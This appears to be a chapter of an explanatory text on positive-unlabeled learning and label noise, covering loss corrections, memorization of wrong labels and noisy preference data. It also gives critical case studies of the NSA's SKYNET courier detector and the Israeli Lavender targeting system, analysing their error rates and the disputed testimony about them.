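Some questions can be answered even when the propensities are unknown. In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another. They assume that the same symptoms imply the same probability of illness in both groups, and that all ill people within a group are equally likely to be diagnosed.

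Suppose doctors diagnose 30% of the patients in group A who have symptom X and 10% of those who have symptom Y. The propensity to diagnose a true case is constant within group A, so patients with X must be three times as likely to have the condition as those with Y, whatever the true risks are. If group A has 100 patients with X and 900 with Y, its relative number of cases is 100 × 3 + 900 = 1,200. If group B has 300 patients with X and 700 with Y, its relative number is 1,600. The condition is therefore a third more common in group B, even if doctors there diagnose so few cases that it appears rarer.

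Shanmugam and Pierson applied the method to intimate partner violence, for which they cite a diagnosis rate of about 25%, and found a higher prevalence among unmarried patients. They suggest checking whether a model without the two assumptions predicts diagnoses better, which would be evidence against at least one of them. Passing this check does not prove the assumptions hold. The method estimates only a ratio between groups, so it does not provide a threshold for deciding who belongs.

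### Ranking massage businesses by risk

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Shomali, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) used positive and unlabeled data to help police choose which massage businesses to inspect for commercial sex. It covered 19,567 American businesses, using 2024 phone-location data on when visitors came, how long they stayed and how far away they lived. The positives were 920 businesses whose phone numbers appeared in advertisements on one adult-services website.

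The researchers first hid a fifth of the weeks in which these businesses had advertised. The classifier ranked a hidden week above an unlabeled one 97% of the time. But the training data still included other weeks from the same businesses, and about 71% of the feature importance came from a business's location and the stability of its demand over the year, which do not change from week to week. The classifier may therefore have partly recognized individual businesses. When the researchers held out whole businesses instead, the figure fell to 83% (an AUC of 0.83).

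In this second test, the riskiest tenth of businesses contained 53% of the held-out advertisers, compared with 10% for a random selection. Each round ranked about 170 held-out advertisers among some 16,000 unlabeled businesses, so the riskiest tenth contained roughly 90 held-out advertisers and 1,500 unlabeled businesses.

The 53% is an estimate of recall for businesses that advertise on this website. It applies to other illicit businesses only if they have similar visitors, and those that avoid advertising may resemble the town members in the road example. Shomali and colleagues point out that the advertisers also received high scores in weeks when they did not advertise. This is weak evidence about businesses that never advertise, because the scores still come from the same 920 businesses. The researchers acknowledge that the patterns may be specific to advertisers, and that lawful businesses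 with evening or local customers may share them.

The 53% figure also cannot hold for all illicit businesses if they are very common. The riskiest tenth contains about 1,960 of the 19,567 businesses. Even if all of these were illicit, they could make up 53% of the illicit businesses only if the data included no more than about 3,700. The study cites an estimate of 9,000 in the United States. If all of those were in the data, the riskiest tenth could contain at most 22% of them. Inspecting a random sample of the unlabeled businesses, both inside and outside the riskiest tenth, would show how many illicit businesses the ranking finds and how many lawful ones it flags.

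## What do wrong labels do to the boundary?

The labels in the last section were correct, although the members who carried them were not typical. Labels can also be wrong, in either of two directions. An undiscovered member becomes an error when the training data treat every unlabeled item as a non-member. A **contaminated positive** is a non-member that carries a member's label, such as a healthy patient with a mistaken diagnosis. (The Israeli military system Lavender, which the next section examines, reportedly had civil defense workers among its training examples.)

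If the phone investigator treats all unlabeled users as non-members, 800 of the group's 1,000 members have the wrong label, but no outsider does. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that PU learning can be treated as this kind of one-sided label noise. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) makes the same connection for items that can belong to several classes.

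Wrong labels do the most harm to methods that must accept every positive example. Suppose 20 of the 200 labeled users were drawn at random from the 97,000 dissimilar ones. The smallest box around all 200 would contain about 80% of the dissimilar users on average, if the two measurements are unrelated among them. A one-class support vector machine, which leaves out the least typical examples, would drop these 20 users but keep any neighbors with wrong labels. Mansouri and Ben-David derive error bounds for positives drawn from any distribution, including contaminated ones, but the bounds depend on how closely that distribution resembles the distribution of true members.

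### Which errors leave the ranking intact

Researchers distinguish three types of label noise by what determines the chance of an error:

- **Uniform noise**: every label is equally likely to be wrong. If there are more than two classes, each wrong class is equally likely to replace the right one.
- **Class-dependent noise**: the chance depends only on the true class. For example, people may label leopards as jaguars more often than they label jaguars as leopards.
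- **Feature-dependent noise**: the chance also depends on the item itself, so a blurred photograph of a leopard is more likely to have a wrong label than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) considers this type the best model of real annotation errors.

Let ρ₊ be the chance that a member lacks the member's label and ρ₋ the chance that a non-member has it. If the noise is class-dependent, an item whose true probability of membership is p carries a label with probability

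(1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p.

If ρ₊ and ρ₋ add up to less than 1, an item's chance of carrying a label rises steadily with p. A classifier that predicts labels perfectly therefore ranks items in the same order as one that predicts membership, though the threshold may differ. An item is more likely than not to be a member when its chance of carrying a label exceeds (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. Under uniform noise, this threshold is still one half. On the phone network under SCAR, ρ₊ is 0.8 and ρ₋ is 0, so the threshold is 0.1, as in Elkan and Noto's method. If the two rates add up to exactly 1, the labels give no information about membership, and if they add up to more than 1, the ranking reverses.

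This result applies to the best possible classifier, and a restricted one may not come close to it. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that even mild uniform noise can reduce simple models, typically linear ones, to roughly random guessing. Under feature-dependent noise, ρ₊ and ρ₋ vary from item to item, so even a model that predicts the noisy labels perfectly can rank items in the wrong order.

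### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Natarajan and colleagues showed how to train on noisy labels as if they were clean, provided the noise is class-dependent. Let ℓ₁ be the loss if an item is a member and ℓ₀ the loss if it is not. The goal is to find a corrected loss L₁ for labeled items and L₀ for unlabeled ones that equal the true losses on average:

(1 − ρ₊)L₁ + ρ₊L₀ = ℓ₁ for members,

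(1 − ρ₋)L₀ + ρ₋L₁ = ℓ₀ for non-members.

Solving these two equations gives

L₁ = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₁ − ρ₊ℓ₀] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

L₀ = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ₀ − ρ₋ℓ₁] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

With ρ₊ = 0.8 and ρ₋ = 0, L₁ is 5ℓ₁ − 4ℓ₀ and L₀ is ℓ₀. Each labeled user counts as five members and minus four non-members. Bekker and colleagues' method gives the same weights to a member with a propensity of 0.2.

The correction requires label errors to occur independently, at rates that depend only on the true class and add up to less than 1. The developer also has to know those rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck for using such methods in practice. Natarajan and colleagues instead chose the rates that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy data.

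Dividing by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ also magnifies chance variation in the sample. If 40% of the labels in each class are wrong, the divisor is 0.2, and the corrected loss can be five times as sensitive to the classifier's scores as the original. The method still reached 98.5% accuracy at that noise level on artificial data that a straight line could separate. On a small heart disease data set, accuracy fell from 83% with 20% of the labels wrong to 57% with 40% wrong. Always choosing the larger class would score about 56%.

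*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the correction to noise that depends on the features, but the formulas then require the error rates for every combination of features. On the phone network, the investigator would have to know how often neighbors in particular had been mislabeled.

### Why errors on neighbors move the boundary most

The table shows the results of Elkan and Noto's method for three sets of 200 labels, assuming that the measured features can separate members from neighbors and that the classifier predicts the labels perfectly. The method accepts anyone who scores more than half the average for held-out labeled users.

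| Wrong labels among the 200 | Members labeled | Neighbors labeled | Other users labeled | Threshold | Users accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all on neighbors | 18% | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1,000 members |
| 100, all on neighbors | 10% | 5% | 0% | 3.8% | 1,000 members and 2,000 neighbors |
| 100, spread over all non-members | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1,000 members |

The second and third rows both contain 100 wrong labels. Spreading them over 99,000 non-members raises each non-member's score by only 0.1 percentage points, but putting them all on 2,000 neighbors raises each neighbor's score by 5 points, which is half of a member's score. The method then gives every neighbor a 67% probability of membership, and precision drops from 100% to 33%.

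Knowing the overall error rates would barely help. In the second row, ρ₊ is 90% and ρ₋ is 0.1%, so the correct threshold for class-dependent noise is 5.05%, just above the neighbors' 5%. If one more of the 200 labels fell on a neighbor instead of a member, the classifier would accept all the neighbors again. If 134 fell on neighbors, the neighbors would score higher than the members, so no threshold could accept the members without also accepting the neighbors.

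Wrong labels also distort the test on held-out labels, which gave a fair estimate of recall when every label was correct. If half of the labels belong to neighbors, a boundary that accepts all 3,000 similar callers scores 100% on that test, while a perfect boundary around the members scores only 50%. An investigator who trusted the test would therefore choose the wrong boundary.

### Do neural networks memorize wrong labels or tolerate them?

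Two well-known experiments seem to disagree about how neural networks respond to wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a random one. A standard image network still learned 100% of these training labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing, compared with 86% when it was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95% of about a million random labels.

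When a network can learn so many different functions, its inductive bias must determine which new items it accepts. Zhang and colleagues also found that explicit restraints on training, such as penalties on large weights, were neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that such networks generalize well even though the set of functions they can learn is not simple.

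Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added randomly labeled ones. On handwritten digits, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per correct one.

These networks could succeed because the correct label was still the most common one. For every 1,010 labels on images of a 7, about 110 were "7" and about 100 were each of the other digits. The random errors roughly cancel out, leaving a small but consistent signal. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with enough data, some networks can tolerate any rate of uniform noise below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, that limit is 90%.

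Rolnick and colleagues also tried class-dependent noise, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until one wrong label became about as common as the correct one. But more noise required more correct labels. Reaching 90% accuracy on digits took about 2,000 correct labels with ten noisy labels per clean one, and 10,000 with fifty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each random label replaced an existing one, so more noise also meant fewer correct labels. This may partly explain why their networks' accuracy fell steadily as noise increased.

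A network can memorize the wrong labels in its training data and still tolerate them, meaning that it handles new items correctly. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. It reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but solved new sums almost perfectly. The model had learned the errors as exceptions to a general rule. Early in training, it gave the correct first digit even for sums whose listed answer was wrong, and it memorized the wrong answers only later. In the finished model, the correct digit was often still detectable one layer before the output, and the last layer then replaced it with the memorized one.

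With more wrong labels, a network can learn the rule and still get new cases wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. When 80% of the labels were wrong, fitting them made the networks answer new sums badly. But the networks had also learned the rule. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums was nearly perfect. They knew what pattern to look for because the mathematics of this task is well understood. A more general method of separating the rule from the memorized wrong labels worked less well.

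A common remedy is to stop training before the model starts memorizing wrong labels, which would have worked for Du and colleagues' model. But Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones from the start, and so did a network they trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that this happens when every training step uses the whole data set.

Memorization matters more when the developer applies a classifier to the data it was trained on, as the phone investigator does. If 100 of the labels are wrong and the network memorizes everything, it accepts those 100 outsiders and rejects the 900 unlabeled members, even if it would classify new users well. The investigator can avoid this by dividing the users into groups and scoring each group with a network trained on the other groups.

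### Finding the wrong labels

**Confident learning** uses such scores to look for errors. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Count the likely errors. For each class, calculate the average probability that the model gives to that class among the items labeled with it. An item counts as a likely error if its probability for a different class reaches that class's average.
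2. Remove the likely errors, using the counts to estimate how many there are for each pair of classes.
3. Train again on the remaining items, with weights that make up for the removed ones.

On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labeled "projectile". It uses averages as thresholds, which keeps it from favoring classes for which the model is always confident. But it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an image's true class, so it can miss errors that concentrate on neighbors.

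In the phone network, the average unlabeled user has a 99.8% probability of being unlabeled, so a labeled user must reach that figure to count as a likely error. If 100 wrong labels are spread over all non-members, each wrongly labeled user has a 99.9% probability of being unlabeled, and the method finds them all. It finds none if the same 100 labels fall on neighbors, because the probability is then 95%. With only 20 wrong labels on neighbors, the probability is 99%, still too low. The method is better at finding unlabeled members. With 100 wrong labels on neighbors, it would correctly flag all 900 of these members, because their 10% chance of carrying a label exceeds the 7.5% average among labeled users.

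Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to find likely label errors in ten standard test sets. For each flagged item they examined, five people judged whether the label was right, and this review confirmed 51% of the suspected errors on average. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets, and that ImageNet's validation set had 2,916 wrong labels out of 50,000. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the items the method had not flagged.

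Most of the errors were systematic, and larger networks reproduced them more often than smaller ones did. On the mislabeled images, the larger networks also matched the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabeled images in the ImageNet test set rose by 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A developer who had only the original labels could not see this, for the same reason that contaminated labels mislead the phone investigator.

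### When the errors look like the right answer

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) tested feature-dependent noise directly in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They degraded CIFAR-10 images with effects such as blur, speckle or low contrast, had four trained networks classify the degraded images, and attached the resulting labels, many of them wrong, to the original clean images. For comparison, they used an existing data set in which unreliable classifiers had labeled clean images.

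They tested ordinary training and two methods designed for noisy labels. One, Co-Teaching, trains two networks at once, and each selects its lowest-loss examples for the other to learn from. The idea is that wrong labels are harder to fit, so they should have a higher loss. The table gives accuracy on correctly labeled test images at similar noise levels.

| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Most inflated class | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching |
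|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable classifiers | 48% | truck, +8 points | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Low contrast | 47% | cat, +19 points | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Speckle (Gaussian noise) | 49% | frog, +22 points | 60.6% | 44.9% |

Degrading the images concentrated the errors in what Islam and colleagues call attractor classes. With speckle, the share of all labels that were "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images labeled "frog" showed a frog. A model can easily fit this many similar errors, so they no longer have a high loss. As a result, Co-Teaching keeps wrong labels and discards correct ones. Compared with the first row, ordinary training lost only 3 to 4 points, while Co-Teaching lost more than 20.

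When about 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, the source of the errors made little difference. The training experiments cover only CIFAR-10, but they suggest that a method's success against one type of noise is a poor predictor of its success against another.

### Wrong labels in fine-tuning and preference data

A language model already trained on a large amount of text can still be sensitive to wrong labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers reversed some of the labels in a set of positive and negative reviews, then fine-tuned three models on it, all far smaller than current leading models. The table gives the models' accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

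| Model | Clean labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 40% of the labels reversed, the correct label was still in the majority, so a learner with unlimited data could have learned correctly despite the errors. With limited data, a majority of 60 to 40 was too small for these models, and Qwen2 did little better than guessing. Adding typing errors to the same share of the reviews lowered no model's score by more than half a percentage point. The labels were reversed at random, and the paper cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, performed well with artificial noise but much worse with realistic noise that depended on the features of the input.

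Wrong labels also affect preference training, in which people choose the better of two answers and the developer trains a model to produce answers like the chosen ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a finding that a 10% increase in reversed choices can reduce performance, measured by how often a model's answers win comparisons, by 30%. Earlier corrections assumed that every choice had the same chance of being reversed. Xu and colleagues let this chance, ε, depend on the length of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the model being trained prefers one of them. If p is the probability that people truly prefer an answer, the probability that the data record it as preferred is

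(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

A pair with ε = 0.5 has no influence on training. When ε is above 0.5, training favors the answer labeled as worse.

The data alone cannot separate p from ε, just as they could not separate membership from propensity in the last section. If raters choose the first answer in 70% of similar pairs, they may truly prefer it 70% of the time and never make mistakes, or prefer it 90% of the time and mistakenly reverse a quarter of their choices. Xu and colleagues' method therefore depends on its assumptions about which features make errors likely. If raters often choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, and confidence is not among those features, the model can learn to favor confident answers.

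Wrong labels can harm a model without lowering its accuracy on held-out test pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a method that adds labels for which of two preferences is stronger. When the researchers reversed a random half of these labels, leaving them with no information, the trained models won fewer comparisons. But for one version of the method, accuracy on familiar kinds of test pairs rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to the noise reducing overfitting.

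## What has happened when such systems were used to find people?

At least two governments have searched a whole population for people who resemble a small known group. In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched phone records from Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. After October 2023 the Israeli army reportedly used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The evidence for the first search is a set of leaked slides, and the evidence for the second is mostly anonymous testimony, which the army disputes.

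### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) made public the NSA slides *SKYNET* (2012). The analysts started with seven phones belonging to known couriers. They wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways, without tracing the couriers' contacts. The search covered about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Eighty features described each phone's calls and movements. The couriers traveled more than typical users.

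To test a detector, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers, then compared the score it gave the seventh courier's phone with the scores of 100,000 random phones. They repeated this for each courier and assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people.

The analysts' first detector measured how far each phone was from the couriers' average. Their second, a random forest, combined the predictions of many decision trees to distinguish the couriers from random phones. Finally, they added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

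The table gives each detector's false positive rate at a threshold that misses half of the couriers. The third column applies that rate to all 55 million phones. The last column counts how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the agency had already "tasked", or selected for surveillance.

| Detector | False positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Tasked phones in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
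| Random ranking | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 |
| Distance from the couriers' average | 20% | 11 million | not reported |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with the added numbers | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The random forest reduced false positives by a factor of more than 100. Some of that improvement probably came from the random phones, which gave the detector information about ordinary behavior that the couriers' average did not contain.

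But couriers are so rare that even a false positive rate of 0.008% may be too high. If Pakistan had 1,000 of them, the last detector would find 500 and wrongly flag 4,400 other people, a precision of about 10%. At the 0.18% rate, precision would be 0.5%. Even at the lower rate, Pakistan would need about 8,800 couriers for half of the flagged phones to belong to them.

The analysts took the 21 tasked phones as a sign that they were on the right track. Chance would have produced far fewer, since 21 is about 33 times the expected number, so the scores were related to something the agency cared about. But a tasked phone might not belong to a courier, and the agency may have chosen some of those phones because of the same travel patterns. The other 479 phones could belong to undiscovered couriers or to neighbors.

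One high-scoring phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. It had the highest score among phones that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, though not the highest overall. A reporter who covers militant groups has reason to visit the same places as their couriers, which makes him a neighbor in the sense used here. The slides list Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood as well as an Al Jazeera employee, and do not treat the result as a mistake. He has denied both memberships.

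### How much can seven couriers establish?

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the program bad science. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that the test is meaningless if the analysts used the same records for both. He was milder in SC Magazine, where he called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

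The small number of couriers makes both error rates uncertain. If a detector finds four of seven couriers, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from 18% to 90%. The false positive rate is just as uncertain, because the threshold that misses half of the seven couriers depends on the score of the middle one. In effect, 0.18% is the share of random phones that scored higher than that one courier's phone. If that courier had traveled a little less, the figure could have been very different.

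Holding out each courier in turn answers part of Ball's objection about reusing records, because the detector that scored each courier was not trained on that courier. But the slides mention 100,000 random phones in connection with both training and testing, without specifying whether they were the same phones. If they were, the random forest had already been trained to treat each one as a non-member, and the rate for the other 54.9 million phones would be higher.

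Treating every random phone as innocent did little harm by comparison. If there were 1,000 couriers, a sample of 100,000 phones would include about two of theirs. This could matter only for the lowest rate, because 0.008% of the sample is eight phones, and one or two of those might have belonged to couriers.

The positive examples taken from intelligence reports may be contaminated, because a report about a courier may also contain the phone numbers of relatives, drivers or people the courier called. Filtering these numbers by travel pattern could remove some mistakes, but it would also favor frequent travelers, whether or not they were couriers. Adding the numbers improved the false positive rate but slightly worsened the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by each held-out courier's rank), which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

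### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Press coverage connected SKYNET with American drone strikes in Pakistan, but the slides do not mention strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether and how the program's results had influenced targeting. The article considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone, and more likely that human analysts had such analysis as one of several sources. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, made a similar guess in SC Magazine. Popular Science says the slides may describe a method that the agency later refined or abandoned.

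The figures of 99,000 and 4,400 are therefore estimates of how many people a threshold would wrongly flag. There is no public evidence that anyone on such a list was attacked because of a score. An agency could also skip the threshold and have analysts investigate the few hundred highest-ranked phones. The harm would then depend on what the analysts checked and what they did with the phones they could not clear.

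### What six officers reported about Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. They described a system that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior members.

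According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The officers also described strikes on marked people in their homes, usually at night, with permission to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

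The officers' accounts differ on timing. One told +972 Magazine that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said that approval to rely on Lavender came at about the end of that period, and that the system was used most widely some weeks later.

### The army's denials

The army rejects this account in a reply that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using artificial intelligence to identify members of terrorist groups or to predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's additional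 restrictions.

The army also said that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, does not strike when the expected harm is excessive, and did not change its legal definition of a target during the war. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a separate reply to +972 Magazine, it denied that a kill list existed. On the day the investigation appeared, an army spokesman quoted in The Washington Times (2024) denied that the army had targeted any Hamas member when it expected 100 civilian casualties, or had automatically approved any attack when it expected 15 to 20.

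The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *‘NAZA’*, whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's earlier reports, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 investigation. According to a Chinese magazine article, Xu (2026), *被指控“叛国”的以色列导演，拍到了什么？*, the film describes a program that analyzed the call patterns of known Hamas members and picked out phones with similar patterns from tens of thousands under surveillance.

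The army, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), categorically rejected the film's allegations and said nobody could verify that the witnesses had served. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the army's position that trained people make the decisions. In a detailed rebuttal on October 1, the army denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignoring the results of strikes, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). In i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the army describes the testimony as anonymous, uncorroborated and from junior intelligence personnel.

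*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

### Is Lavender a PU learning system?

The army has not published Lavender's algorithm. The best evidence about its design is a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, who appeared as "Colonel Yoav". Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that he described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used "positive unlabeled learning" (PU learning) and first operated in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system with the same underlying technology. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak describe Lavender itself as PU learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview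 about their research on it.

The lecture supports some of what the officers said. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, the colonel explained that his unit ranked people by their likeness to known militants and then chose a threshold. The army has said that it uses no system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with the colonel's account, unless the army had dropped the tool or does not count a ranking as a prediction. But the colonel also emphasized that people make the final decisions, so the only evidence for the claims about hasty review is the officers' testimony.

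The colonel presented the 2021 operation as a success. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that the army identified 200 targets with the unit's technology. It quoted the colonel as saying the system found leaders of rocket units in "a large pool of known militants". If that description is accurate, the task was far easier than finding militants among all of Gaza's residents. Everyone in the pool was already a suspected militant, so an error would usually mean attacking the wrong militant. In a search of the general population, most people who could be wrongly marked are civilians.

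### Errors at the boundary

The officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender sometimes marked people whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, including police officers, civil defense workers and militants' relatives. If the target concept was membership of a military wing, the boundary had spread to people who only resembled members. A relative may call a militant every day, and a police officer may be in touch with many people in the Hamas government.

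The 90% check gives some idea of how many such errors there were. The staff sampled people the system had already selected, so the 90% is a precision. With several hundred people in the sample, chance would move it by only a few percentage points. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked wrongly, or 0.16% of Gaza's population. That is close to SKYNET's rate of 0.18%. The precision could still be far higher than SKYNET's because the army was looking for tens of thousands of people in a much smaller population.

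However, a precision measured at one threshold does not apply to a lower one. A senior officer, B., told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the check covered a list of 20,000 people and a lower threshold later extended the list to 37,000. If half of the 17,000 people added did not belong, the whole list would contain 10,500 errors, and its precision would be 72% instead of 90%. An officer who still assumed 90% would underestimate the errors by about two thirds.

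The known militants may also have differed from those the army wanted to find. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. If the training data came mainly from more prominent members, the labeled militants were far from a random sample, and neither the scores nor any estimate of the group's size would be reliable for junior members.

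War can also change how non-members behave. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 recommends building a "target machine" and includes frequent changes of phone or address among its examples of suspicious features. Many civilians do both in wartime. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used these features, but if it did, displacement would have raised the scores of people with no connection to any armed group.

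B. attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to militants giving their phones to a son, a brother or another man. The score may have been right for the phone's previous owner, but the strike would hit whoever was carrying it now. Moving the boundary would not prevent this error, so someone has to confirm who has the phone.

### A loose definition of "operative"

A learner can also faithfully reproduce a developer's concept that is itself too broad. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defense workers, whom the source did not consider militants.

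If the army counted civil defense workers as operatives, marking more of them was not an error by the system's own standard, and a better algorithm with more data would have found them more reliably. If they were in the training data by mistake, they were mislabeled positive examples, and the source warned that their communication profiles made the system more likely to select other civilians. Outsiders cannot tell which case is true by looking at the list, because the same people appear on it either way.

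The meaning of the 90% figure also depends on the definition. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed civilians there. A civil defense worker could count as a correct result under that standard but as an error if the standard were membership of the military wing. Elsewhere, +972 Magazine describes the other 10% as people who were not members of the military wing, so it is unclear which standard the staff applied. More sampling would not resolve this, because reviewers would still need to know which definition to use.

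SKYNET searched for couriers, and Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. This is in effect a rule about the threshold, because it puts the burden of proof on the attacker. When Just Security wrote, the US Defense Department's law of war manual denied that the law contains any such presumption.

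Even a perfect boundary around the right concept would not have protected the families of people attacked at home. Their deaths would result from the decision to strike a house and the number of civilian casualties the army was willing to accept, so they would not show up in the system's false positive rate or precision.

### Twenty seconds of review

Human reviewers could in principle have caught errors of either kind. B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, and that he "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The army says that an analyst independently examined every target.

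As B. described it, the check could not detect the most likely mistakes. It relied on the assumption that the military wings had no women in them, so any woman on the list was an error. But it could not distinguish a male militant from his brother, a policeman or a civil defense worker. Each woman the officers rejected was also a known false positive, so a rising number of women would have been a sign that the list was getting worse for men as well.

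*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists Lavender's loose definitions of a target and its 10% error margin separately from the option for operators to defer to the system. The distinction matters when trying to fix such a system, because a more accurate classifier would reduce only the errors at the boundary. It might also weaken review, since B. reported that officers stopped making more thorough checks once they found that Lavender was usually right.

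Ben Daniel (2026) argues in the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the system's purpose was to supply targets faster than the army's earlier procedures could, and that accuracy was never the main problem. He adds that when approval takes seconds, a human signature reveals little about who is being killed. One of the officers defended the same practice to +972 Magazine, saying that there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant and that the army had to accept the margin of error.

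### Reporters looking for surveillance planes

In 2017 BuzzFeed News used a similar method with much less at stake. It trained a classifier on the flight patterns of known government surveillance planes, then searched flight-tracking data for others like them. The classifier found some, but it also flagged skydiving planes, which circle over one place much as surveillance planes do.

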